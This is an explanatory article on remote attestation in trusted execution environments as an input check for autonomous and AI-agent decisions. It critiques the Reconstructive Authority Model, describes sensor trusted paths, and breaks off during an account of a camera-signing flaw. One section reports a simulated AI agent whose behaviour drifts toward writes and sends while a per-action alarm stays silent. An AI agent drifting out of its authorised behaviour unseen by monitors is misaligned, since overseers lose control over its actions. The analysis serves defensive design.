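# Trusted execution environments as an input check for autonomous decision systems, and what attestation cannot establish

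## How an enclave vouches for the data it receives

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor that shields the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who run the computer. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprints and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them to customers who do not want the host to see their data. A TEE can also sign a statement that identifies the program it has loaded and includes a short piece of data that the program supplies. Producing and checking these statements is called remote attestation.

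Software that moves money, controls equipment or runs an AI agent without waiting for a person depends on data that arrive through computers other people control. With attestation, it can refuse to act until it holds a signed statement that a known program handled the data and that nobody altered the program or the data. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a reference architecture for this kind of check, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, a technical standards body, and gives examples of its use. A bank's back-end system might refuse to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state. The controller of a power grid or a chemical plant might accept commands only from devices that have passed attestation.

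### The hardware

On an ordinary cloud server, a customer's software runs in a virtual machine. The cloud company manages that machine through a hypervisor, a lower layer of software that can read and write any part of the host's memory and can pause or copy the virtual machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes away most of this power. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) lists three properties that make this possible: isolation, which stops outside software from reading or changing the protected program; protected memory, which the hardware encrypts and guards against tampering; and remote attestation. An enclave is a single protected program or virtual machine running in a TEE.

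Intel's SGX protects part of a single application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. In SEV-SNP, a small separate processor on the chip holds the encryption keys, so the hypervisor can read memory only in encrypted form (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Nitro Enclaves, which are stripped-down virtual machines that a customer splits off from a rented server, called the parent instance. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, they have no permanent storage, login or outside network connection, and even the parent's administrator cannot reach the data inside.

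Users of these designs must trust different parties. AMD's SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as an attacker, and its users rely on AMD's chips, firmware and keys, and on the host not physically attacking the running machine. In Amazon's design, the Nitro Hypervisor measures the enclave and issues the attestation report, so anyone who relies on a Nitro enclave relies on Amazon. The operator can also stop an SEV-SNP enclave from running by withholding resources or switching it off, so a system that waits for an attestation report needs a rule for what to do if none arrives.

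### Attester, verifier and relying party

RFC 9334 names the parties in attestation. The attester, here the enclave and the hardware that measures it, produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result, for instance by releasing a payment. The verifier depends on two other parties. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware and its signing key, and a reference value provider specifies which measurements are acceptable. One organisation can play several of these roles, and a payment system may well run its own verifier.

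Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its choice. The passport model saves work by letting the attester reuse a result, but the result becomes less current over time. In both models, the relying party treats the attester as non-compliant until it receives an acceptable result.

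### Signing and checking, step by step

When the host loads a program *f* into an enclave, the hardware computes a measurement *m*, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single byte yields a completely different string. On SEV-SNP, the separate processor builds *m* one page of memory at a time, hashing together the result so far, a hash of the new page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. Loading the same code at a different address, or the same pages in a different order, therefore produces a different *m*. Nitro divides the measurement among numbered registers. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists separate hashes for the whole image file, the operating system kernel and the application, along with some that identify the parent server and whoever signed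 the image.

The verifier now sends the enclave a nonce, an unpredictable value that it will use only once. The program receives its input *x* and produces a result *r*. It then commits to all three by computing

*d* = Hash(nonce, *x*, *r*)

and passing *d* to the hardware for inclusion in the report. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use the same construction without the nonce. The hash is there partly for want of space. SEV-SNP leaves 64 bytes in its report for the program's own data, which is room for a hash but not for a bank statement. Nitro allows up to 1,024 bytes and has a separate field for the nonce.

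Next the platform signs *m* and *d*, along with details such as its firmware versions, using a key that *f* never holds. AMD derives this key from the firmware versions and from secrets fused into the chip during manufacture, so the same chip with different firmware signs with a different key. On TDX, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the hardware first produces an internal report on the virtual machine. A special SGX enclave on the same host then confirms that the report was produced there and signs it with a key that Intel vouches for. The result is an attestation report, which Intel and others also call a quote.

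The verifier, holding the report along with *x* and *r*, makes these checks:

1. The signature is valid, and a chain of certificates connects the signing key to the vendor's root certificate. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of AMD's root, because an attacker on the network could substitute a fake one, and to look for revoked certificates.
2. The platform's patch status is acceptable. Old firmware may have known holes, so the verifier sets a minimum version.
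3. The measurement *m* equals the expected value, and debugging is off. A Nitro enclave that someone has started in debug mode reports measurements made up entirely of zeros.
4. The hash of the nonce, *x* and *r*, which the verifier computes for itself, equals *d*.
5. The nonce is the one the verifier issued for this request. Where the nonce is an ingredient of *d*, the comparison in step 4 settles this too.

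A verifier that stops after the first check knows only that the report came from genuine hardware, which an attacker can buy and load with any program.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in many computers, attests a whole host in a similar way. As the machine starts, other components feed the hash of each component into the TPM's registers. The final register values depend on what loaded and in what order, and the TPM signs them on request in a statement called a quote. The TPM does not isolate programs, so whoever controls the operating system can still read and change what runs on top of it. Like an enclave, though, it can bind data to a signature. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) put a nonce and the hash of an AI agent's recorded outcome into a TPM quote. The check rejected both a forged outcome presented under a valid quote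 and an old quote replayed against a new nonce. Sokolov simulated the TPM in software, so the experiment tested the logic of the binding but not the strength of the hardware.

### What the verifier may conclude

If every check passes, the verifier may conclude that a genuine TEE, at an acceptable patch level, loaded a program with measurement *m*. It may also conclude that, after it created the nonce, code in that enclave requested a signature over *d*, the hash of this nonce, this *x* and this *r*. Both conclusions assume that the signing key is still secret, though researchers have forged reports on some chips. Martinico and Kohlweiss note in *AGATE* that cryptographic proofs about protocols that use TEEs commonly treat attestation as an ideal signature over a program's output. They doubt whether any real TEE meets that ideal, given the number of published attacks.

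The hardware signs whatever bytes the program gives it, so the signature alone does not establish that *x* was the input. A program could take in two messages, compute *r* from one, and hash the other in place of *x*, and the hardware would still sign the resulting *d*. To rule this out, somebody has to read the source code of *f*, see that it hashes the same *x* it computes on, build it, and confirm that the build has measurement *m*. Jin and colleagues rest their own guarantee on this reasoning, that the inputs and outputs are genuine because the program that commits to them is public. Anything the program used but left out of the hash, such as an exchange rate it fetched, needs the same scrutiny.

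Asad and colleagues point out that linking source code to *m* requires a build that is reproducible byte for byte, since even a timestamp inside a file can change the measurement. If the code is secret, an outsider sees only a hash. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that joins cryptography and AI, describes a workaround in which an auditor inspects the private code and ties the findings to its hash. A verifier who sees that hash in a report can then rely on the audit, but this means trusting the auditor, and people often adopt the scheme to avoid having to trust someone who reads the code for them.

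A verifier also has to read the program to learn where *x* came from. Enclaves receive data through machines their users have reason to distrust. A Nitro enclave, for example, is connected only to its parent server, so every byte it receives passes through the parent. Attestation does not stop the parent from inventing a message. The program has to check the source's digital signature or open an encrypted connection that ends at the source, and the verifier can tell whether it does so only by reading the code. Even then, the measurement *m* describes the program as it was at launch, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug to take over the enclave.

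### A balance of 12,000 euros

Suppose a company uses software to manage a bank account, with a rule to top it up from a reserve whenever the balance is worth less than 13,000 dollars. The bank sends a signed message *x* that gives the account number, a balance of 12,000, the currency (euros) and the time, 09:00. A program in an enclave verifies the bank's signature, applies the rule and returns a decision *r*. At 1.10 dollars to the euro, the account holds 13,200 dollars, so the right decision is to do nothing.

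Suppose an intruder on the host now changes 12,000 to 2,000 before the message reaches the enclave. Even a one-digit change invalidates the bank's signature, so the program rejects the message. If the intruder instead waits and changes even one digit in the copy of *x* that goes to the verifier, the hash the verifier computes will not match *d*, and the report fails verification.

Now suppose there is no intruder, but the programmer overlooked the currency field. The program reads 12,000 dollars, finds the account 1,000 dollars short, and orders a transfer of that amount. Every check passes. The chip is genuine and fully patched, *x* is the message the bank signed, and *r* is what the program computed from it. The measurement also matches, because the expected value is the hash of the faulty program. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for AI agents, makes the general point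 that a TEE "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given". Checking signatures would not reveal the mistake, though a careful reading of the source code might have.

The example separates four properties that the word "verified" tends to run together.

Data is authentic if it came from the stated source and nobody altered it on the way. Here, the bank's signature and the hash *d* establish authenticity, provided the program checks the signature and computes the hash correctly.

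Semantic validity means that the data are true and mean what the decision rule takes them to mean. The program that mistook euros for dollars misinterpreted its data. The bank could also supply false data, for example by crediting another customer's deposit to this account, and its signature on the wrong balance would still be valid. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) makes the same distinction for an AI system that scores grant applications: "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." Attestation shows which model and scoring rules processed an unaltered application, but not whether the scores are fair.

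Coverage is the extent to which the observed data include everything that determines whether the action is correct. Suppose the balance is true and the program correctly reads it as euros, but the message omits a payment of 9,000 euros that the company has ordered for that evening. The program leaves the account alone, and by nightfall the account holds 3,000 euros. Fernandez (2026) builds a theory of autonomous action on this gap in *Reconstructive Authority Model*, arguing that cryptography can guarantee that a program computed correctly on what it observed, but not that it observed enough to justify acting.

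Freshness means that the evidence is recent enough to describe the situation at the moment of action. Suppose the verifier sends its nonce at 10:00 and a second later receives a report containing a bank balance from 09:00. The nonce proves that the report was signed after 10:00, but the money may have left the account at 09:30. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report may be much older than the signature, and that the signer is responsible for making sure they are still current. This is difficult because many TEEs have had no trusted clock of their own, although AMD's current processors add secure timekeeping. One remedy is for the bank to include the verifier's nonce in the message it signs, which shows that the balance itself is recent. The acceptable age of the evidence depends on how fast the situation changes, so it differs greatly between a moving vehicle and a bank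 account.

### From the world to the action

In an automated system, an input passes through several stages before the system acts. It starts as a state of the world, such as the money in an account and the claims on it. A sensor or data source turns that state into data. In this example the source is the bank's ledger, but in other systems it may be a camera or a price feed. A channel carries the data, often across machines that the recipient does not control, to the enclave, which computes on the data and obtains its report. A function called the constructor then determines from the current inputs whether an action is authorised. Based on the result, the execution gate carries out the action, narrows it or blocks it.

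An attestation report covers the enclave's part of this path. If the program checks the source's signature, coverage extends back through the channel to the moment of signing. Errors made before then, such as a wrong ledger entry or a camera registering an object that is not there, still reach the enclave with a valid signature. Later in the path, the constructor may run inside the enclave, where *m* covers its code, or on an ordinary computer, whose operator the relying party has to trust. The gate almost always extends beyond the enclave, because a payment has to go through a bank and a valve has to physically turn.

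## A bank transfer approved on incomplete information

In the example of the company account, the bank's message was genuine and the program read it correctly, but the message omitted a payment due that evening. Marcelo Fernandez, an independent researcher, designed the Reconstructive Authority Model for cases like this, in which the system lacks a relevant fact. Fernandez defines a system as having authority to act only if the facts at that moment justify the action, regardless of earlier decisions. The model appeared in April 2026 in a series of papers on governing AI agents. Fernandez wrote all of them, and they often rely on one another's results. The evidence for the model is a worked example and a simulation with synthetic data, and Fernandez lists trials on real payment systems as future work.

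### The transfer

In the worked example, an AI agent is due to transfer 10,000 dollars. At time *t*₀ the system finds a low risk score, an active account, a permitted jurisdiction and consistent behaviour, and authorises the transfer. Before the money moves at *t*₁, the user's IP address changes to one in a new location, a parallel session shows anomalous behaviour, and a regulatory alert comes in about a possible restriction. Fernandez stipulates that the transfer is now invalid and compares how three systems would handle it.

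Before paying, the attested system checks that the facts it can prove still match those at *t*₀. If the internet address is one of these facts, the system detects the change and halts. But suppose the address is not one of them, the designers did not think to compare parallel sessions, and the alert arrives by a route outside the proof system. The facts the system can prove are then unchanged, so every check passes and the system sends the money.

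The oracle-extended system also receives facts from an oracle, a service that fetches and signs outside data. A fraud-detection company could be the oracle. The system still pays if the oracle's model lacks the fraud signal, or if the signal has not reached the oracle by *t*₁.

The reconstructive system disregards the approval given at *t*₀ and reassesses whether the transfer is justified. It requires a consistent identity, stable behaviour, regulatory compliance and an intact context, including location and device. In Fernandez's account, the system detects conflicting signals and finds part of the state unknown, so it cannot confirm all four conditions and halts. Fernandez adds that if the change of address is legitimate and the anomaly is only noise, the system will establish this and make the transfer.

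This comparison gives the reconstructive system better information than the other two. It halts because it receives the warning signs, and the others pay because they don't receive them. An attested system with the same signals could halt too, as it does when the address is among its proven facts. The reconstructive system would also pay if the alert had not reached it, its regulatory field still held the value "compliant" from that morning, and the other three conditions held. A program can easily detect an empty field, but it can't tell from the value alone whether a filled one is outdated.

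The Decentralized Identity Foundation independently describes this problem in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*. It warns of systems that no attacker has broken into but that keep running after the reason for their authorisation has changed or disappeared.

### From observation to action

The reconstructive system first observes what it can of the current state and sorts it into what Fernandez calls a coverage envelope, which has three parts: the proven state, the declared assumptions, and an acknowledged remainder that the system cannot observe. For the transfer, the proven state might include a signed risk score. A declared assumption might be that the fraud service reports any alarm within a minute. The remainder might include the customer's dealings with other banks. Designers can list something in the remainder only if they have thought of it, so the envelope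 may omit a fact that matters to the decision.

Next, the system verifies the integrity of its inputs in an enclave. If attestation fails, it halts immediately.

If attestation succeeds, the constructor, a function *F*, takes the envelope and the requested class of action, such as transfers of up to 10,000 dollars. Its conditions must be satisfied, so it requires positive evidence that the transfer complies with regulations. The attested system looks for signs of trouble instead, and may pay because it has received no alert.

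The execution gate acts on the constructor's result. If *F* authorises the full class of action, the gate carries out the transfer. If *F* authorises only part of it, the gate narrows the action. A bank that could not confirm the customer's new location might allow 200 dollars. The gate halts if a required condition is false, or if a required fact is unavailable and *F* returns "undefined". In the second case, the system may look for the missing fact and try again. The gate can also record its reasons for an auditor.

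Every action goes through this process from the beginning, and no approval carries over to the next. The repetition takes time, which could matter in a system that makes many decisions a second. Fernandez allows the system to store facts that change slowly, as long as it discards them after any observable change.

Fernandez's published code for the constructor is simpler than the design. It takes a set of facts and returns true, false or undefined. The surrounding loop pays if the answer is true and otherwise halts. The code has no input for declared assumptions and no way to authorise a smaller transfer, so it illustrates the rule about missing facts but not the narrowing of actions.

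### The jobs that remain for attestation

Fernandez keeps attestation as a supporting layer to establish that the observed inputs are authentic, prevent manipulation of the constructor, and protect the execution gate from interference.

For the transfer, the first job is to authenticate the risk score, which the program does by checking the scoring service's signature. An intruder who cannot forge a score might instead delete the regulatory compliance condition from *F*. The verifier would detect the changed measurement only if the intruder made the change before launch, so protecting *F* while it runs also requires a record of what enters the enclave after launch.

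Someone could also bypass the gate without changing *F*, by sending a payment order directly to the bank. Attesting the gate helps only if the bank refuses orders from anywhere else. A gate that must act within milliseconds may also have no time to wait for an attestation report.

Attestation can also cover the declared assumptions if the list of them is part of the measured configuration. An auditor can then confirm which list the constructor used, but not whether the assumptions were true. Fernandez leaves the question of whether the transfer is justified entirely to *F*.

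### Two worlds with the same proof

Fernandez's case against relying on attestation alone rests on Theorem 5.1 of the April paper. At *t*₁, the transfer may be unrestricted, or a regulator may have restricted it a minute earlier in a notice that has not arrived. The attested system can prove the same facts in both cases, so a fixed rule that uses only those facts gives the same answer in both. Approval would let an invalid transfer through in the second case, while refusal would block a valid one in the first. Stronger cryptography cannot help, because the signed data are identical.

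More formally, let *S* be everything about the real state that bears on the transfer, and let *P* be the part the system can prove. Fernandez calls the difference between them the state gap:

*δ* = *S* \ *P*

Let *G* be the attested system's decision rule, and let *F* be the function that gives the correct answer from the full state. The theorem asserts that there are cases in which

*G*(*P*) = true and *F*(*S*) = false.

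Fernandez proves this by starting from a *P* that *G* approves, picking a fact from the gap, and giving it a value that invalidates the transfer. *G*'s decision depends only on *P*, so *G* still approves the transfer.

The proof assumes that the gap contains something and that the validity of the action depends on it. These premises do not hold for every decision. If the only rule is that a transfer must not exceed the balance on a particular ledger, and the enclave reads that ledger at the moment of payment, no hidden fact can change the correct answer. The premises are easy to accept for fraud decisions, because no bank observes everything its customers and their impostors do.

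Fernandez makes the stronger claim that the gap is unavoidable for any system with finite memory and local observation, and cites another paper in the series, *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026), as proof. But the theorem in that paper is narrower. It concerns an alarm that goes off when any single action by an AI agent breaks a fixed rule. An agent can gradually change its overall behaviour without breaking such a rule, so the alarm can stay off whether or not the agent still behaves as it did when someone authorised it.

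Fernandez illustrates the point with a simulated agent that has six tools. Reads and queries fell from 72% of its actions to 26%, while writes and sends rose from 20% to 70%. The alarm never went off, because neither of the two forbidden tools was among the agent's six and the agent stayed well within the limit on delegation. A second monitor compared the same record of actions with a snapshot of the agent's original behaviour. The drift began at step 50, and this monitor detected it at step 256. The record therefore contained evidence of the drift, which the alarm had discarded. The simulation shows that alarms that look at one action at a time can miss such drift, but it does not prove that some relevant fact always escapes observation.

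In the April paper, Fernandez also uses a counting argument to claim that a system making fewer observations than there are facts must miss at least one fact. But a single observation can report many facts, as a bank statement does, and Fernandez assumes the shortage of observations without demonstrating it. Theorem 5.1 is therefore best read as saying that if the correct decision depends on a fact outside the proven state, attesting to that state cannot guarantee the correct decision.

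Another of the paper's citations is wrong. The reference for a system called ATLAS leads to a 2020 paper on DECO, a different system, which lets a user prove to others that data came from a particular website. The theorem and the simulation do not depend on the reference, but it does not support anything Fernandez attributes to ATLAS.

### Does the constructor escape the theorem?

Fernandez concludes from Theorem 5.1 that authority must be a function of the real state *S*, and that a system must halt if it cannot observe enough of *S*. But a working constructor has no more direct access to *S* than an attested program does. It reads a set of observations, *O*. In Fernandez's published loop, all of *O* goes through the attestation check before the constructor reads it, so the constructor works from the same kind of evidence as the attested system.

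The argument about the two worlds therefore applies to the constructor as well. If *O* is the same in both, its answer is the same in both. To be certain of never approving an invalid transfer, it must follow a strict rule:

approve only if the transfer is valid in every state consistent with *O*.

If some unobserved fact could always invalidate the transfer, no set of observations satisfies this rule, and the constructor must always halt. To approve anything at all, the designers have to exclude some possibilities in advance. With *H* standing for the declared assumptions, the rule becomes:

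approve only if the transfer is valid in every state consistent with *O* and *H*.

An approval under this rule is correct if *H* is true. If the fraud service takes an hour to report an alarm but the limit in *H* is one minute, the constructor can approve an invalid transfer even when every input is authentic and every required field is filled.

A list of required variables is an assumption of the same kind, because it implies that nothing outside the list can invalidate the action. Fernandez's constructor requires identity, behaviour, regulation and context. If all four are in order but criminals have taken over the recipient's account, the constructor approves the transfer. The designers can add the recipient's account to the list, but they then need a reason to believe the longer list is complete.

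The proof of Theorem 5.1 contains an example of this failure. Fernandez chooses the hidden fact so that *F* returns true on the proven state alone. A constructor that reads only that state and does not list the hidden fact as a requirement will approve the invalid transfer, as the attested system does.

The legitimate change of address raises the same difficulty. Fernandez expects the reconstructive system to approve the transfer if the customer is travelling and halt it if the requester is an impostor. If both cases produce the same address, device data and session activity, the constructor must treat them alike. It needs another fact to tell them apart, such as the customer's answer to a phone call.

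The design is still useful because it makes designers write down what an action depends on, which lets other people challenge the list, and it stops the system from paying when it detects that a required fact is missing. Fernandez also suggests that operators should respond to frequent unnecessary halts by getting better data, not by overriding the gate. A program in an enclave can have all of these benefits by running the constructor as its decision rule, and Fernandez recommends this combination. The choice is then which decision rule to use, and attestation can show which one the enclave loaded.

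### Between the check and the payment

Even a complete list of facts can go out of date between the check and the payment. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) describes another transfer, in which a policy engine checks the balance of a shared ledger and allows a debit. Before the debit goes through, another transaction reduces the balance below the required amount, but the system still pays, based on the old balance.

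Checking again immediately before the debit shortens the interval but does not eliminate it, because the second check and the debit are still separate steps. Fernandez proves that if outside events can occur between the check and the action, a system that separates them cannot guarantee that every action is permissible when it happens. The remedy is to make the check and the action a single indivisible step, which the paper calls an atomic decision boundary. A bank could, for example, put both inside one database transaction so that nobody can change the balance between them.

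By this standard, the loop in the Reconstructive Authority Model has the same weakness. It observes the state, verifies it, runs the constructor and then pays, in separate steps. If the regulatory alert arrives between the observation and the payment, the transfer goes ahead. Attestation takes time, which lengthens that interval.

A bank can lock its own ledger while it decides whether to approve a transfer, but it cannot stop a regulator from issuing an alert or a thief from opening another session. For facts held elsewhere, either the bank has to decide how much delay it can tolerate, or the rule has to change so that validity depends on something the bank can check. Regulators could, for instance, apply a restriction only to transfers that begin after the bank has received notice of it. That would settle which transfers are valid, but it would not recover money already sent to a criminal.

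The IETF's *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026), an Internet-Draft rather than an adopted standard, proposes a similar gate. An independent component must verify the authority for an operation immediately before the operation can have any external effect. If the authority is absent, stale or revoked, the operation fails. How well this protects against late changes again depends on whether anything can happen between the verification and the effect.

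### The simulation

Fernandez tested the three systems in a simulation with five variables: identity, behaviour, regulation, context and "emergent" factors, which no system can reliably observe. Of the simulated changes, 30% were observable changes to identity or context, 25% were delayed regulatory changes, 25% were hidden changes to emergent factors, and 20% were ambiguous signals about behaviour. Fernandez reports 100,000 steps at each level of coverage, but earlier in the paper reports 10,000 steps per model.

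The main measure is the invalid execution rate, the share of executed actions that were invalid. Two other rates give the share of invalid actions that the system halted and the share of valid actions that it halted. The first three columns of results below are for 10% coverage. The percentage presumably refers to the chance of observing each variable, since a tenth of five variables would be half a variable.

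| System | Invalid execution rate | Invalid actions halted | Valid actions halted | Invalid execution rate at full coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attested | 0.423 | 0.145 | 0.053 | 0.233 |
| Oracle-extended | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.111 | 0.233 |
| Reconstructive | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These figures imply that invalid actions were very common in the simulation. Let *q* be the share of all proposed actions that were invalid. The attested system executed 85.5% of the invalid actions and 94.7% of the valid ones, so

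0.855*q* / (0.855*q* + 0.947(1 − *q*)) = 0.423,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.45. The oracle-extended system's figures give the same value. A system that approved every action would therefore have an invalid execution rate of about 0.45, only slightly worse than the attested system's 0.423. If one proposed transfer in a thousand were invalid, and the attested system halted the same proportions as before, its invalid execution rate would be about 0.0009. The published rates cannot serve as estimates for a real bank.

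The results at full coverage point to a different flaw in the comparison. Even though the attested and oracle-extended systems now observe everything, 23.3% of the actions they execute are invalid. Fernandez explains that both treat an undefined value as harmless and proceed unless they find a definite violation. Fernandez gave them this decision rule, and attestation does not require it. A program in an enclave can just as easily halt when a value is undefined. Security engineers have recommended this kind of default since the 1970s, with the system denying access unless it finds a reason to grant it. Some deployed systems may well ignore the advice, but changing the rule would correct them.

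At 10% coverage, the reconstructive system halted every invalid action and no valid one. Theorem 5.1 rules out a perfect record for any system that lacks the deciding facts, so the simulated constructor must have received facts that the other systems did not. If each of the four required variables were independently available 10% of the time, all four would be available in one step out of 10,000, and a constructor that halts on missing data would halt at almost every step. Even at 90% availability, it would have all four in about 66% of steps.

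Fernandez says the simulation had no unnecessary halts because *F* covers exactly the components that determine whether an action is actually valid. The same variables therefore produce both the constructor's answer and the correct answer Fernandez scores it against. A designer in the real world does not have the correct list of components in advance, and the simulation does not measure what happens when the list is wrong.

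The published code never checks the emergent variable. If a hidden change to that variable could make an action invalid, the constructor would sometimes approve invalid actions, and its invalid execution rate would be above zero. The reported rate is exactly zero, so either emergent changes never affected validity in the simulation, or the code Fernandez ran differs from the code in the paper. Fernandez nevertheless claims the simulation shows that the model prevents hidden drift, among other failures.

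A fairer baseline would be an attested system that halts whenever a required value is missing or undefined. Given the same four variables and conditions, it would make the same decisions as the published constructor. Comparing the two would show whether reconstruction adds anything beyond a safer default. The simulation would have to give both systems identical observations and include some invalidating facts that neither receives. It would also have to count unnecessary halts, since a system that never acts has an invalid execution rate of zero.

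### Execute, deny or halt

In May 2026 Fernandez published a follow-up on running the model in a working system. The system has three outcomes: execute, deny and halt. It denies a transfer when the available facts show that the transfer is not allowed, and halts when it lacks the facts to decide. The loop in the April paper stopped the same way in both cases. The distinction is useful because a denied request is finished, while a halted one may need only another piece of information.

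For the 10,000-dollar transfer, a halt would start what Fernandez calls a recovery loop. The system identifies the unresolved variables, such as the regulatory status and the reason for the new location. It then seeks more data, perhaps by querying the regulator's database and asking the customer to confirm the trip, or reduces the scope of the transfer, before running the constructor again. If the result is still undefined, the system stays halted or passes the case to someone else.

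Fernandez contrasts the three outcomes with those of established policy systems, which the follow-up describes as binary, and gives XACML, a standard language for access rules, as an example. But a draft access-policy standard from OASIS, the industry body behind XACML, lists four possible decisions: permit, deny, indeterminate and not applicable. A 2007 OASIS committee message, *New Issue#83*, explains that a policy can require an attribute to be present, and that its absence may then produce an indeterminate result. A separate outcome for missing data therefore dates back to at least 2007. The recovery loop also specifies what the system should do next.

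The follow-up also introduces a measure of uncertainty for each variable. If the uncertainty exceeds a set bound, the system treats the variable as unresolved and halts. Fernandez had said in the April paper that the model needed no such threshold. Yet the follow-up also rejects systems that act on "acceptable risk", because it holds that any uncertainty about a required variable, however small, leaves authority undefined. Some threshold is hard to avoid in practice, because fraud scores and location checks are never certain. But a system that accepts small uncertainties will sometimes accept false values. If each of the four required variables is wrong 1% of the time when the system accepts it, and the errors are independent, about 4% of approvals depend on at least one false value (1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039).

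Fernandez proves that the recovery loop eventually leads to a decision, but only if every required fact becomes available in finite time and conditions stay stable long enough to evaluate it. If the regulator never answers, the transfer can remain halted indefinitely. Fernandez accepts this and argues that in safety-critical systems halting is always better than acting without established authority. That is doubtful even for payments. If the 10,000 dollars were a loan instalment due at five o'clock, halting until six could put the customer in default, so the designers would have to weigh that harm against the risk of fraud.

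## Cameras and LiDAR units that sign false readings

A bank can sign an account balance because the balance is already data. Drones, cars and chemical plants depend on sensors, which must convert a physical quantity into numbers before any hardware can sign them. A signature can authenticate those numbers even if they were wrong before signing.

### From a movement to an enclave

*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of physical attacks on sensors, describes the parts that most modern sensors share. A transducer responds to the physical quantity being measured. A drone, for example, senses changes in its motion with an accelerometer, and in many accelerometers the transducer is a microscopic weight on springs, whose movement produces a weak electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a filter removes noise, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns the result into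 numbers many times a second. An interface then sends the numbers to the main processor over a few wires.

A sensor's reading arrives in a register, a storage slot a few bytes long. A driver, the software that operates the sensor, copies the reading into memory, where an enclave can collect it. If the enclave is the first component to sign the reading, the driver or the operating system could already have changed it.

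A digital signature is computed on bits, so the earliest a sensor can sign a reading is immediately after the analog-to-digital converter. The transducer, amplifier and filter always come before that point, however well the rest of the path is built.

A trusted path protects a reading as it travels from the sensor to the program that uses it. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) compares more than a dozen designs. Fortress puts selected driver operations inside a TEE. SGXIO gives a trusted driver exclusive use of the device and encrypts the readings for the enclave, so the operating system carries only ciphertext. Both keep driver software in the trusted part of the system, and designs that move unencrypted readings also depend on correct access settings at every step. The paper cites a flaw in Qualcomm's TEE that let one trusted application read sensor data from an interface that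 another had opened.

### A path without a driver

SensorGuard-RV removes the driver from the trusted path once the device has started. Noori and Shepherd built it on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, using an open-source processor and an accelerometer.

At start-up, trusted firmware sets the accelerometer's range and sampling rate. It then flips a one-way switch that connects the sensor to a small dedicated controller and disconnects it from all software until the next reset. Programs can still request a reading, but they cannot see the raw response or change the settings.

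For each request, the controller reads two axes of acceleration, encrypts them and publishes a packet

*P* = (*s*, *C*, *T*),

where *s* is a sequence number, *C* the encrypted reading and *T* a 128-bit authentication tag. Anyone who changes any part of the packet without knowing the secret key will almost certainly cause a mismatch with the tag. Untrusted software then copies the packet through ordinary memory to the processor. There, a new instruction recomputes the tag and releases the reading into a register only if the tag matches and *s* is higher than in the last packet it accepted.

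The sequence number stops an attacker from replaying an old packet, but it starts again after a reset. The hardware therefore also draws a 96-bit random number *E* each time the controller takes over the sensor, and encrypts each reading with the nonce

*N* = *E* ‖ *s*,

which is *E* followed by *s*. A packet recorded before a reset fails the check afterwards because *E* has changed.

The same secret key creates and checks the tag, and the key never leaves the chip, so an outsider cannot verify the tag as they could a signature. To convince a remote relying party, the program that receives the reading would need its own attestation report. SensorGuard-RV does not provide one, and its security argument depends on the assumption that this program runs as written.

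A verified reading takes 5,191 clock cycles, or 51.9 microseconds at 100 MHz. Communication with the sensor takes 4,901 of those cycles, and the two cryptographic engines take 30. The system completes 19,015 requests a second, compared with 18,057 for the same processor with an ordinary driver. The gain probably comes from replacing the driver's byte-by-byte polling with dedicated hardware, though Noori and Shepherd did not test that change separately from the cryptography.

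The protection requires more circuitry and power. The design uses 5,104 lookup tables, the basic logic blocks of an FPGA, compared with 1,954 in the ordinary system. Nearly all the additional blocks belong to the cryptographic engines. Estimated power rises from 118 to 368 milliwatts, which would matter in a battery-powered sensor. That figure comes from design software, and Noori and Shepherd did not measure the board.

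The design also does not establish how old a reading is. The accelerometer produces 100 new measurements a second, so when packets are sent at full speed, about 190 in a row can carry the same measurement, each with a new sequence number. An attacker who controls the copying software can also hold back a packet and deliver it later, as long as the processor has not accepted a newer one. Noori and Shepherd leave limiting the age of readings to future work.

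They also exclude physical attacks on the circuit board and manipulation of the quantity the sensor measures. If someone replaces the accelerometer with a chip that outputs invented numbers, the controller will encrypt and authenticate those numbers.

Formal proof would not remove this limit. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for machine-checked proofs about systems that combine attested and untrusted code, and applies it to an example with a trusted sensor. The sensor in the proof is a model, so the result applies to a real device only if that device behaves like the model.

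### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware 2.00 for its Z6 III camera, introducing the Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon intended the service mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust in their pictures. It follows C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity for recording a picture's origin and edits. A participating camera holds a certificate from Nikon and signs its photographs as it produces them.

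About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Horshack's account appears in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*. The camera's multiple-exposure mode blends two pictures into one, and the user can choose a raw file on the memory card as the first. The camera accepted any valid Z6 III raw file, including one from a different Z6 III.

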